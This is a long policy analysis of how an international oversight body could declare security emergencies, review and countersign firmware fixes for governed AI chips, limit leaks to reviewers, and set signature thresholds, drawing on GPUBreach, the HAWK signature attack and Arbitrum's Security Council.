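There is no public confirmation that attackers have exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA or AMD data-centre GPU. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies the whole Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and adds some other exploited flaws, had 1,825 entries on November 30, 2026, and listed neither company as a vendor. The vendor list is less conclusive for Google and Intel, which also make AI accelerators, because they have entries for other products.

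Attackers have exploited GPU flaws in other kinds of chips. YMS360's *Full CISA KEV catalog* lists three that CISA added on June 3, 2025, all in Qualcomm chipsets and filed under mobile devices. Two of them let unauthorised commands run inside the GPU. Attackers also target the software around AI chips. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) includes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models. The YMS360 catalog's vendor list also includes AMI, which makes firmware for servers' management controllers.

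So data-centre GPUs may have a clean record partly because attackers have easier targets nearby, and partly because security software on the host can detect little of what happens inside a GPU. An oversight body that waited for a KEV entry before declaring an emergency would not have declared one for NVIDIA's chips so far. That would probably have been about right, but it means the trigger is untested on these chips.

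*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a serious attack using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips where rapid access to one row of cells flips bits in the next. The researchers flipped bits in the page tables, which keep one program's memory separate from another's. A program without special privileges could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The team extracted cryptographic keys and model weights, and cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to zero by altering a single branch in the code. They also used the driver to take full control of the host computer.

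The researchers demonstrated this Rowhammer attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with memory error correction switched off. Two cloud providers they checked rented out such cards with error correction off by default. The largest AI chips use a different type of memory, HBM, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when they wrote. NVIDIA's notice lists several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, as possibly affected.

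New software would only partly fix this. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables away from users' data and check everything the GPU sends back. Those changes would block the attack they built, but the bits would still flip. Error correction makes the attack harder, yet Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory have flipped more bits at once than the correction could detect. Lin and colleagues point to defences inside the memory chips to remove the weakness, but firmware can't add those.

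GPUBreach was reported to NVIDIA in November 2025, and its code has since been published. It would have counted as an emergency if any public exploit were enough, but not if the exploit had to work on a governed chip and the treaty covered only HBM accelerators. If somebody did get it working on those accelerators, there would be an emergency with no complete fix to sign. The oversight body should therefore be able to declare an emergency before a patch exists, so that operators can start on stopgap measures.

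### Who wants the fix

The evidence needed, and the people likely to object, depend on whom the flaw harms.

**Flaws that harm the operator.** In a case like GPUBreach, an attacker steals the operator's model or takes over its machines. The operator wants the fix and has good reason to hand over logs, and the vendor normally wants the fix too. But an approver may want to prolong the review if its intelligence service could use the flaw against a rival's data centres. No single approver should therefore be able to block the emergency declaration.

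Some flaws let the operator escape the limits, such as a bug that lets it reset the counter recording how much computation a training run has used. The operator loses nothing from such a bug and may prefer to keep it. Its home government may also want to keep it if the extra computation serves national aims. The party that knows most about the flaw may therefore stay silent, and nobody will report a break-in.

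CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue would probably not list a flaw that operators use to evade limits on their own chips. CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, and in this case the owner consents. Evidence of evasion would have to come from elsewhere, such as a whistleblower or a mismatch between a site's power use and its reported computation. Since evasion is so hard to observe, demonstrating the flaw on an unmodified chip should be enough to declare an emergency, even if nobody is known to have used it.

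Reviewers also need to check the fix more closely to make sure it restores the old limit and does nothing more. A vendor or an approver could use the patch to tighten a limit that other states had agreed to.

Some flaws, such as a serious one in the GPU System Processor, could do both. The oversight body should then accept evidence that meets the rules for either case and assume that some operators won't cooperate.

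The signatures themselves may fail if someone steals a signing key or finds a way to forge signatures without one. The chips would then accept an attacker's firmware as genuine, and a properly signed fix would look no different from a forged one.

Requiring two signatures limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief with only the vendor's key cannot produce a release that governed chips accept, and if three of five approvers must sign, a thief with one approver's key still needs two more. Any arrangement that lets chips accept the vendor's signature alone removes the protection against a stolen vendor key, so the oversight body would have to shut the arrangement off as soon as it suspected theft.

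A break in a signature scheme's mathematics is worse, because it can defeat every key that uses the same scheme. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described such an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had come through two years of expert review in a US standards competition. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, guided by one researcher, found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

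The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If every step took equally long, 2^64 steps would take about 28,000 years on the same machine.

No real system was at risk, because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody had deployed it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it experimental. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks before publication. If AI chips had relied on HAWK-256, the flaw would have been an emergency during those weeks, because anyone else who found the attack could have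 forged firmware within a day.

When it sets the rules for the chips, the oversight body can require the vendor and the approvers to use signature schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery is unlikely to break both. The chip needs the code and keys for both schemes from the factory, because no update can alter its first boot code. If both signatures use one scheme and that scheme fails completely, replacing the chips may be the only secure remedy.

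An attack that runs in practice is unusually easy to confirm. The oversight body can generate a test key, choose a message and ask the finder to forge a signature on it. A theoretical result is much harder to judge. In the same project, Claude found an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. A result like that should lead to a planned replacement, and be treated as an emergency only when forgery looks affordable for a well-funded attacker.

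### Who declares an emergency, and who can object

Nobody has run this procedure, so its time limits are suggestions.

1. Anyone can report a flaw: the vendor, an approver, an operator or an outside researcher. The report goes to two duty officers at the oversight body, who work for different approvers and are on call day and night.
2. The officers have four hours to compare the report with the table below. Either of them can declare an emergency, but rejecting the report takes both.
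3. If the vendor reports exploitation and can't yet share the evidence, the officers accept its signed statement for 24 hours. The declaration then lapses unless the evidence has arrived.
4. Every approver hears of the declaration at the same time, and any approver or the vendor can object within 24 hours.
5. Three technical examiners, none from the objector's country or the vendor's, rule on the objection by majority within another 24 hours.
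6. A declaration expires after 14 days unless the examiners renew it.

| Problem | Evidence that is enough | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the operator | Listing in one recognised catalogue; logs or a memory image from an attack; public exploit that works on a governed chip | An approver that could use the flaw |
| Lets the operator escape limits | Demonstration on an unmodified governed chip; measurements that contradict its reports | The operator's home government |
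| Breaks the signatures | Forged signature on a test message; credible evidence of a stolen key | The owner of the key |

An objection filed at the last moment would get its ruling 52 hours after the report. The review should continue in the meantime. If objections suspended it, one approver could delay any emergency review by two days, even with an objection that failed. Continuing wastes little work, since the reviewers can stop if the objection succeeds.

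One officer is enough to declare an emergency because the declaration only speeds up the review, and approvers must still sign the release. Requiring a majority of approvers to declare would make the emergency route harder to misuse, but several governments would have to answer within hours, and waiting for them could cause the delay the procedure is meant to avoid. If a declaration also let the vendor release the patch without the approvers' signatures, one officer would not be enough.

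Step 2 needs people who can read exploit code at any hour, so even this light version requires a permanent technical staff. Filling two posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 2,190 shifts a year. If each person works about 200 shifts a year after weekends, holidays and illness, that requires eleven people.

### Measures that need no new signature

Operators can often reduce the danger before there is a countersigned fix. These measures use settings and firmware that the chips already accept:

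| Measure | Helps against | Little use when |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the machine's management network off from the internet | Remote attacks on management controllers | The attacker is already inside |
| Stop sharing GPUs between customers | Attacks from another customer's program | The operator's own software is malicious |
| Switch off the vulnerable feature | Flaws confined to that feature | Running workloads depend on it |
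| Move valuable models to other machines | Theft of model weights | Every machine has the same flaw |
| Refuse all firmware updates | Stolen keys and forged signatures | The forged firmware is already running |
| Post inspectors or meter the site's power | Operators escaping limits | The excess is too small to measure |

An operator could stop the GPUBreach attack as published by turning on error correction or switching off unified memory, a feature that lets the GPU and the host share memory addresses. According to Lin and colleagues, error correction takes up about 6% of the card's memory and reduces its speed by up to 10%. Over an assumed 25 days of review and installation, a 10% slowdown would lose the equivalent of 2.5 days' work, compared with 25 for switching the machine off.

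A stopgap allows enough time for the countersignature if it starts early and blocks most attacks. In the opening example, attacks begin on day 0 and the countersigned fix is running on day 31. If a stopgap starts on day 3 and blocks a share *f* of attacks, the total risk is equivalent to 3 + 28 × (1 − *f*) days without protection. That is 5.8 days if it blocks 90% of attacks and 17 if it blocks half. A fix with only the vendor's signature and no stopgap would have meant 10 days, so the stopgap makes up for the slower countersigned fix only if it blocks at least 75% of attacks. Combining the quicker fix with the 90% stopgap would reduce the total to 3.7 days. All these inputs are assumed.

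The calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt. A setting that removes the vulnerable code from use may work for weeks, whereas a filter that recognises one known exploit may fail as soon as someone rewrites it. Reviewers should count on the extra time only when the measure stops attackers from reaching the vulnerable code.

It also assumes that the operator applies the measure. When a flaw lets operators escape limits, relying on their own settings makes little sense, so others must control any stopgap, such as inspections or a power meter outside the building. Those measures can reveal a breach but can't stop one in progress.

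If a risky feature can be turned off only by changing the firmware, that stopgap needs a countersignature too. The treaty can make stopgaps easier by requiring ordinary firmware, which is already countersigned, to include off-switches for such features. Reviewers would have to make sure that no switch disables a limit the treaty imposes.

No stopgap removes attackers who got in before it started. In its notice of the June directive, CISA (2026) told agencies to check, in certain cases, whether someone had compromised a machine before they patched it. An operator of governed chips could begin by comparing each chip's attestation with the list of countersigned releases. That would reveal a chip running unapproved firmware, but not an attacker who had only copied the model and left.

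## Reviewing a fix in hours without leaking the flaw

Before the approvers sign a fix, they need to establish that the binary, the machine code the chip will run, comes from the source code the vendor has shown them. They also need to establish that it changes only what the fix requires and gives no one a new power over the chip, such as a hidden command to shut it down. Petrie and Aarne set similar goals for their guarantee processor, which should contain no back doors for surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders escape the rules.

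Nobody could establish all this from scratch in a day. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 30 person-days on a full firmware review of Caliptra, the open design that already checks two signatures. That is three working weeks for the pair, which happens to match the ordinary review assumed in the opening example.

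Even then, the consultants could not read everything. Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, but the code contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks that switch off part of this protection. The consultants concentrated on the blocks that an outsider's commands could reach.

Checking the repairs was much quicker. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* reports 26 vulnerabilities. The team retested the fixes in the week of October 9, 2023, and found one new problem. If two people spent five eight-hour days on this, each fix took about three hours of work. An emergency review can therefore be quick if it covers only the changes and the reviewers already know the rest of the code.

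### From source code to signature

The reviewers start by compiling the vendor's source code themselves. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. The reviewers compare the digest of their file with that of the vendor's release, leaving out the signatures, which they cannot recreate without the vendor's key. If the digests match, the code they are about to read is the code that the chip will run.

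Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. The compiler may record the time or a folder name, or process the files in a different order on another machine. The vendor can remove these differences, but not at short notice, so the treaty should require every routine release to build reproducibly. The reviewers also need to check the compiler in advance, because a compromised one could insert the same back door into everybody's copy and the digests would still match.

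Next, the reviewers list the lines of source that have changed since the last release the approvers signed, mostly using software. They should also compare the old and new binaries, because a different compiler setting can remove a protection without changing the source.

Then they read the changed code. They have to understand the flaw well enough to judge whether the new code fixes it and whether each change is necessary. They also look for new commands, new keys, wider access to memory, and changes to the rules for accepting later updates.

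A few hours of reading cannot rule out a deliberate weakness, because a well-designed one looks like an ordinary mistake. The most serious flaw that Kisliakov and colleagues found in Caliptra's boot code was in the firmware check. A malicious chip around Caliptra could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean file and then load a harmful one. A reviewer reading a short list of changed lines could easily miss such a flaw, because it depends on how two operations overlap.

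Finally, the reviewers run the release on real chips. This regression test shows whether the exploit now fails and whether everything else still works, including the functions that the treaty governs. The testers should also try variations on the exploit. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes updates for two newly disclosed flaws. Both were related to flaws the company had already disclosed, and one was a bypass for an earlier flaw.

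Governed chips would refuse the release because it has no countersignature yet, so the testers need special chips that also accept a test key. The oversight body would have to guard these chips closely, since anyone who obtained both a test chip and the key could run firmware that no approver had seen.

For a release with one fix, the times might look like this:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
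| Rebuild the binary | 2 hours | Assumed; earlier releases have built reproducibly |
| Compare with the last approved release | 1 hour | Assumed; mostly automatic |
| Read the changed code | 4 hours | About 3 hours per fix in the Caliptra retest, rounded up |
| Regression test | 8 hours | Assumed; starts as soon as the rebuilt binary matches |
| Decide and sign | 1 hour | Assumed; signing officers are on call |

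The steps take 16 hours if done one after another, or 11 if the comparison and the reading are done while the tests run. Only the reading time is based on any measurement, and it depends on an assumption about how many people did the retest.

A larger release needs more reviewers. Reading 15 fixes would take 60 person-hours, so nine people would have to work in parallel to finish before the tests did. GPU firmware is probably also harder to read than Caliptra's, which its developers wrote to be open and small.

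### When the vendor won't show its source

All this assumes the vendor shares its source code. If it doesn't, the reviewers cannot rebuild the binary and must work from the machine code. They can still find the functions that changed, but they will need longer to work out why and will be less sure that a change is harmless.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to examine a proprietary system from outside. Just to describe how NVIDIA built the system its GPUs use to protect confidential data during processing, the researchers had to intercept messages between components and piece together scattered public documents. Petrie and Aarne likewise expect auditors to find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to verify than a dedicated guarantee processor.

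A vendor that refuses to show its code to several governments may still show it to one outside laboratory. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called SAFE on this basis. According to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), Microsoft and Google helped set it up so that cloud companies would not each have to commission an audit of the same device.

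Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the process from the reviewers' side:

1. The vendor hands over its design documents and circuit diagrams, and gives the laboratory access to its engineers.
2. The laboratory writes or checks a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device and how.
3. It reviews the firmware. The basic review looks for flaws in the source code, a second level examines how components trust one another, and a third covers physical attacks.
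4. The vendor repairs what the laboratory found, and the laboratory retests it.
5. If the vendor agrees, the laboratory issues a short public report.

For a later release, the vendor shows the laboratory what has changed since the last endorsed version, and the laboratory concentrates on those changes. An emergency review would work the same way.

The public report carries the laboratory's digital signature and identifies the firmware by its digest, as the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE, 2023) requires. An inspector could therefore compare a chip's attestation with the report to confirm that the chip was running the reviewed version. The laboratory should also compile the binary itself, so that the digest in its report comes from the source code it reviewed. SAFE reviewers already describe features such as remote updates, debugging tools and commands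 that need no authentication. The approvers would want much the same list when they check a patch for new capabilities.

Some makers of AI chips already accept outside review of this kind. Bryankel reports that AMD prototyped a short SAFE report for its MI300X accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 has passed a US government test of its cryptography, FIPS 140-3 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped with the application. The certificate shows that NVIDIA will let outsiders certify a closed chip, but an approver couldn't use it to check whether a later patch adds a hidden command.

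SAFE would need several changes before governments could rely on it. The vendor chooses the laboratory and decides whether to publish the report. The vendor can also withhold findings while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. Under a treaty, the oversight body should choose the laboratory, or preferably two laboratories from different countries, and the reports should go to every approver.

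SAFE also has no pass mark. A report confirms that a competent review took place and lists what it found, and the buyer decides whether that is good enough. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting one laboratory's service, describes a companion standard from January 2026 that sets requirements such as mandatory rollback protection. That standard covers ordinary security, so the approvers would have to write their own requirements for the governed functions.

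The rules on who may review are more useful without changes. A SAFE laboratory must not belong to a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits. New laboratories spend a year on probation, and the programme can remove any laboratory that loses control of its signing key.

### What AI reviewers can do

AI systems could speed up the reading, and they are already good at finding ordinary flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Models have improved much since then, as Claude's attack on HAWK showed.

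People may need much longer to check an AI's finding than the AI needed to produce it, as they did with Claude's attack on a weakened version of AES. In an 11-hour review, a long list of plausible warnings could do more harm than good unless each came with a test the reviewers could run.

The approvers also have a different task from the contestants, which is to detect whether a vendor has deliberately hidden a new capability in a small firmware change. A system that finds planted bugs in open-source programs may or may not be good at that. The oversight body could test this itself by having one team hide back doors in copies of old releases and another count how many an AI system finds and how many clean releases it wrongly flags. Until the system does well on both measures, AI should help human reviewers decide where to look, and people should decide whether to approve the fix.

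The system should run on the oversight body's own machines. If reviewers sent the code to a commercial AI service, the company running it would also learn of the flaw.

### Why each reviewer is a possible leak

A fix usually shows where the flaw is. If the new code checks the length of a message before copying it, a reader can infer that the old code copied messages of any length, and that an overlong one might let an attacker overwrite memory. Every reviewer learns enough to start building an attack on chips that don't have the fix yet.

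Suppose five approvers each use six reviewers, and each reviewer has a 0.5% chance of leaking the flaw. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. With a single team of six, it is about 3%. The inputs are assumed, and the calculation treats leaks as individual lapses. If a government passes every flaw it sees to its intelligence service, the number of reviewers hardly matters.

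Secrecy is worth keeping even after attacks begin, because a leak could spread the flaw from one careful group to many.

The SharePoint attacks show how hard it is to prove a leak. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws through its Active Protections Program, so that their products can block attacks as soon as a patch comes out. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told members about the SharePoint flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025. Microsoft dates the first attempts to exploit them to July 7. It has attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The third group began using the flaws to spread ransomware on July 18.

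Some experts concluded that a member of the programme had probably misused the information. The timing fits, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. China denied any involvement, and Microsoft would not discuss the state of its investigation.

Microsoft has restricted early warnings about flaws in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, its spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reported that the warning programme's Chinese members, about a dozen companies, would get only a general description, at the same time as the patch. Under the programme's current rules, Microsoft sends companies in such countries general information, without exploit code, six hours before its monthly patches. Other members get guidance 24 hours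 ahead, or five days if they have a good record.

Microsoft had relied on confidentiality agreements before. Its *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* records that it removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching one. Such an agreement allows punishment after a leak but can't make the leaked information secret again.

A treaty could not easily copy Microsoft's tiers. The companies in the programme have no say over whether a patch comes out, whereas an approver under the treaty could withhold its signature. A state that got six hours to review a fix when its rivals got five days would have good reason to refuse to sign.

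### Laws that require companies to report flaws

Some governments will learn of a flaw even if the approvers keep it secret. Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) reports that the duty also covers products the companies use, so a Chinese data centre that found a flaw in its AI chips would have to report it too. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* gives the same limit for vendors, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* lists it as current law.

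Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that reports can reach organisations that carry out attacks, but not how often those organisations use them. Microsoft saw Chinese state groups use more unpatched flaws in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

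China also bars researchers from releasing exploit code, and DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) reports that the maximum fine for unlawfully releasing information about flaws has risen tenfold, to 1 million yuan (about $141,000). These rules might discourage a reviewer from leaking a flaw to the public, but they do not stop a company from passing it to the state.

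The European Union's rule is narrower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a product sold in the EU only if it learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw. It must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The response team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other member states, but can delay this on security grounds. Like CISA's catalogue, the Act would not cover operators who use a flaw to escape limits on their own chips.

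Suppose the vendor in the opening example learns of the flaw one day after the first attack, which is an assumption. Counting from that attack, the deadlines fall like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The EU's early warning is due |
| 3 | China's report is due |
| 4 | The EU's fuller notification is due |
| 6 | The tested fix is ready and the approvers' review can begin |

If the vendor sells in both markets, China and several European governments may know about the flaw before any reviewer sees the fix. Keeping the fix from them would then protect less than it seems to, but it would still help, because a source-code change and a working exploit reveal much more about the flaw than a short notification does.

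The United States has no equivalent rule and relies on voluntary reports to companies, but its agencies also keep some flaws secret for use in their own operations. The review procedure should assume that several approvers would have a use for what their reviewers learn.

### Limiting what the reviewers can leak

The most secure arrangement is to bring the reviewers to the code. A neutral team employed by the oversight body would work on secured premises, without phones or outside connections, and stay there until the fix was public. Until then, only its verdict would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a comparable facility, a data centre where inspectors could re-run a country's AI workloads and which all sides would trust not to leak them. They call that a tall order and say that work on it must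 start early.

Governments may not accept a verdict from people they did not choose, so each approver could send one examiner, under the same confinement. Confining people for a three-week review would be unreasonable, but they can stay in a building for 11 hours. The shorter review would also ease the conflict with China's reporting rule. Even if the rule applied to a Chinese examiner, who would learn of the flaw on arrival, the fix would be public long before the 48-hour deadline.

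The alternative is to send the flaw report and the fix to every approver at the same moment. No state would get a head start, and each could begin protecting its own data centres. But this also gives the flaw to every approver's intelligence service, and an approver with few AI chips would have more to gain from attacking than from defending. Supporters of this approach can answer that each government would know its rivals had the same information and so would have a reason to finish the review quickly, but that seems a weak safeguard when a flaw can be exploited in minutes. It would be better to tell all the approvers at once that an emergency exists and which chips it affects, and keep the details on the secured premises.

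A third possibility is to give the approvers the binary but not the flaw report. They could check it for new powers without being told how to attack the old version. But a skilled reviewer can find the flaw anyway by comparing the two binaries, and AI makes that faster. A reviewer who doesn't know the flaw also can't tell whether a change is necessary. Withholding the exploit still denies an attacker the most immediately useful item, which is presumably why Microsoft removed exploit code first. So this method could suit approvers that have no examiner on the premises, provided the people inside have read everything and vouch for the fix.

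These measures help little if the signed fix then sits unused. Once enough approvers have signed, whoever holds the complete release could install it on its own chips and attack everyone else's. The approvers should deliver their signatures to the oversight body, which would publish them all within the same hour. The vendor could send operators an encrypted copy of the release beforehand and publish the key when the signatures come out, so nobody would have to wait for a download.

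Holding back a finished fix would leave every chip exposed for longer. Operators may need days to install it, while attackers can start comparing it with the old version immediately, but that is true whenever the vendor publishes. Operators can reasonably ask for some warning. The oversight body could announce only the hour of release and the affected chip models a little in advance, so that operators could save their work and have staff ready.

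## Fast tracks agreed in advance

After the reviewers finish, the approvers still have to sign, so an 11-hour review saves little time if governments then take a week to authorise their signatures. A fast track is an advance agreement on how to collect those signatures quickly. The chip still requires both the vendor's signature and the countersignature, but the approvers can agree to require signatures from fewer of them, delegate the signing, do some of it early, or treat silence as consent.

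### A lower threshold for security fixes

Suppose each of five approvers has a 0.9 probability of signing within 12 hours, independently of the others. The chance that all five sign in time is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1, or 33%, so at least four sign in time 92% of the time, and at least three do 99% of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance within 12 hours | Chance within 24 hours | Approvers to corrupt or coerce for a bad release | Refusals that block a fix |
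|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 95% | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 99.9% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 99.999% | 3 | 3 |

The 24-hour column assumes that an approver who misses the first 12 hours has a 90% chance of responding in the next 12. All these inputs are assumptions. In every case, an attacker would also need the vendor's signature.

Requiring four of the five signatures instead of all five brings most of the gain. Going from four to three adds seven percentage points in the first 12 hours and almost nothing by the end of the day, but an attacker then needs signatures from only three governments instead of four. Four of five looks like the better choice unless half a day matters a great deal.

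The treaty would have to define a security fix and name the people who decide which updates meet the definition. The chip can't check whether an update is really a security fix, so any update can pass under the threshold for fixes if enough approvers are willing to call it one.

Arbitrum, a pair of blockchains built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, had this problem until 2024. Its Security Council, a committee of 12, could change the software immediately with nine signatures, or after a 13-day delay with seven. Nine members were supposed to be able to stop a bad change that seven had approved, but once seven of the 12 had agreed, only five were left to object. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Improvement Proposal* (2024) concluded that the system was only as secure as the seven-signature route, and the holders of Arbitrum's voting tokens raised that threshold to nine.

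If a treaty required five signatures for rule changes and four for fixes, four signers could likewise change the rules, unless the hardware limited what a four-signature release could do. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, acceptance can depend on conditions besides the signatures. For example, the boot code could accept a four-signature release only if it expires within 30 days and leaves the list of approvers' keys unchanged. It would have to enforce both limits itself, since malicious firmware would ignore them. Even then, a bad release could do a lot of harm in 30 days, such as leaking a model.

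### Approvers who are absent together, and approvers who refuse

Absences can share a cause, which the table does not account for. Several governments close for the same holidays, and an outage at one cloud or messaging company could cut off several signing officers at once. The attackers exploiting the chips might also cause such an outage.

Suppose a shared failure stops all five approvers 5% of the time, while each is still available 90% of the time overall. Each then has a 94.7% chance of signing when there is no shared failure. The chance of getting at least three signatures within 12 hours falls from 99% to 95%, so missing that threshold becomes six times as likely. The chance that all five sign rises from 59% to 72%, because absences tend to coincide. A lower threshold helps with scattered absences but does little about shared ones, which require separate networks, backup phones and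 a duty roster that takes account of everyone's holidays.

A diplomatic quarrel does more damage because waiting doesn't end it. If two allied approvers stop signing, a four-of-five threshold can't be met. A three-of-five threshold then needs all three remaining approvers, who would all sign within 12 hours 73% of the time and within 24 hours 97% of the time.

The chip receives no signature whether an approver is absent or refusing, so the approvers need a way to tell each other which it is. The treaty could require each approver to send either its signature or a signed refusal with a reason. If neither arrived within 12 hours, the oversight body would call the approver's deputy. If a refusal arrived, examiners from other countries would test the reason. The deputy would be used only for absences, because using one to get round a refusal would mean signing for a government against its will.

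An approver might pretend to be absent to avoid giving a reason for refusing. The oversight body can't prove this from one missed deadline, but regular drills would show whether an approver answers promptly when nothing is at stake.

### Vetoes over security fixes

Aarne and Petrie give two reasons why major states would insist on a veto. A group of states with enough votes could write a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or it could use the rules to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A release labelled as a fix could contain such rules, so a state with these fears would want its veto to cover fixes as well as new rules.

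An approver can also use its veto over fixes to bargain. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in four approvers' data centres and the fifth approver owns few governed chips. Delay hurts the other four much more, so the fifth can ask for something in return for its signature, such as looser export controls.

Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar threat from firmware that expires. If the approvers can't agree on the next release, every chip locks down. An approver that had secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Letting a majority extend the current release would keep the chips running, but in a security emergency that release has the flaw.

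There is a reasonable case for keeping the veto even for emergency patches. Aarne and Petrie point out that some people may want a veto over the whole industry, because AI development would then need the consent of every major stakeholder. A hidden change is also most likely to get through in an emergency, when reviewers have only hours. If one country's examiner finds a back door and the others don't believe the finding, only a veto lets that country stop the release. And a major state that can't have a veto may stay out of the treaty, which would leave its chips ungoverned.

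The main reply is that vetoing a new rule leaves everyone with the arrangement they had already accepted, whereas vetoing a fix leaves them with a flaw that attackers are using. Two refusals are also enough to block a release under a four-of-five threshold, and a state that has found a real back door should be able to convince one other approver.

The approvers could also postpone the veto. Four of the five signatures would be enough to release a fix that expires after 30 days, and the permanent version would need all five. The fifth approver could still refuse on day 30, but the vendor would have had a month to remove whatever that approver objected to. If they still disagreed, a majority could extend the temporary release so that the chips stayed patched.

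If a flaw harms only the operator, the objecting state could also keep the patch off chips in its territory, since that state would bear most of the risk. The state could not have this option if the flaw lets operators escape the treaty's limits.

This seems a better deal than an absolute veto, but some major states may reject it if Aarne and Petrie are right about how such states negotiate. A treaty with an absolute veto would depend on getting all five signatures quickly.

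### Signers on call and a standing committee

Keeping signing officers on call is the least controversial fast track because it changes nobody's voting power. If each of the five approvers has two officers, and each officer independently has a 90% chance of being available within 12 hours, there is a 99% chance that a given approver can sign in that time and a 95% chance that all five can. With only one officer each, the chance that all five can sign falls to 59%.

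The approvers would have to write down who the officers are, where they keep their keys, and what they may sign without asking a minister. The last item matters most, because an officer who has to ask a minister can't sign until the minister answers. An approver could instruct its officer to sign any fix that passes the agreed review unless its own examiner objects. The main security drawback is that more people have access to a key, and the key has to be usable at any hour.

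Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat. If such a group has five members and all must agree, it has only a 59% chance of signing within 12 hours, on the same assumptions. With one such group among the five approvers, the chance of getting four signatures in that time falls from 92% to 83%. The group would do better to delegate its signature to one officer.

The approvers could also delegate all emergency signing to a committee of named engineers whose keys the chips accept. Suppose the committee has 12 members and needs nine signatures, as Arbitrum's does now. Two of the five approvers nominate three members each, and the other three nominate two each. Any three approvers have at most eight nominees between them, so a release needs signatures from the nominees of at least four. Four refusals block a release, so the nominees of any two approvers can block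 it together, but one approver's nominees can't block it alone.

Politically, this works like a four-of-five threshold, but enough signers are more likely to be available in time. If each member has an independent 90% chance of being available within 12 hours, at least nine can sign 97% of the time, compared with 92% for at least four of five governments. The improvement would be smaller if nominees from the same country tended to be away together.

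The protection each approver gives up depends on how independent the engineers are. If governments can instruct their nominees, disputes between governments will spread to the committee. If they can't, each approver has handed its veto to people who may be easier to bribe or threaten than a government. The founding document should therefore specify who can instruct and dismiss members, how long they serve, and what they may sign.

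### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum has run a committee of this kind through several emergencies. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* provides three routes for changing the software:

- Token holders can vote on a change. The whole process typically takes at least 42 days.
- Nine of the 12 council members can approve routine maintenance. This skips the vote but keeps the waiting periods that follow one, about 18 days in all.
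- In a security emergency, nine of the 12 can make any change with no delay. The council must later publish a report explaining what it did and why.

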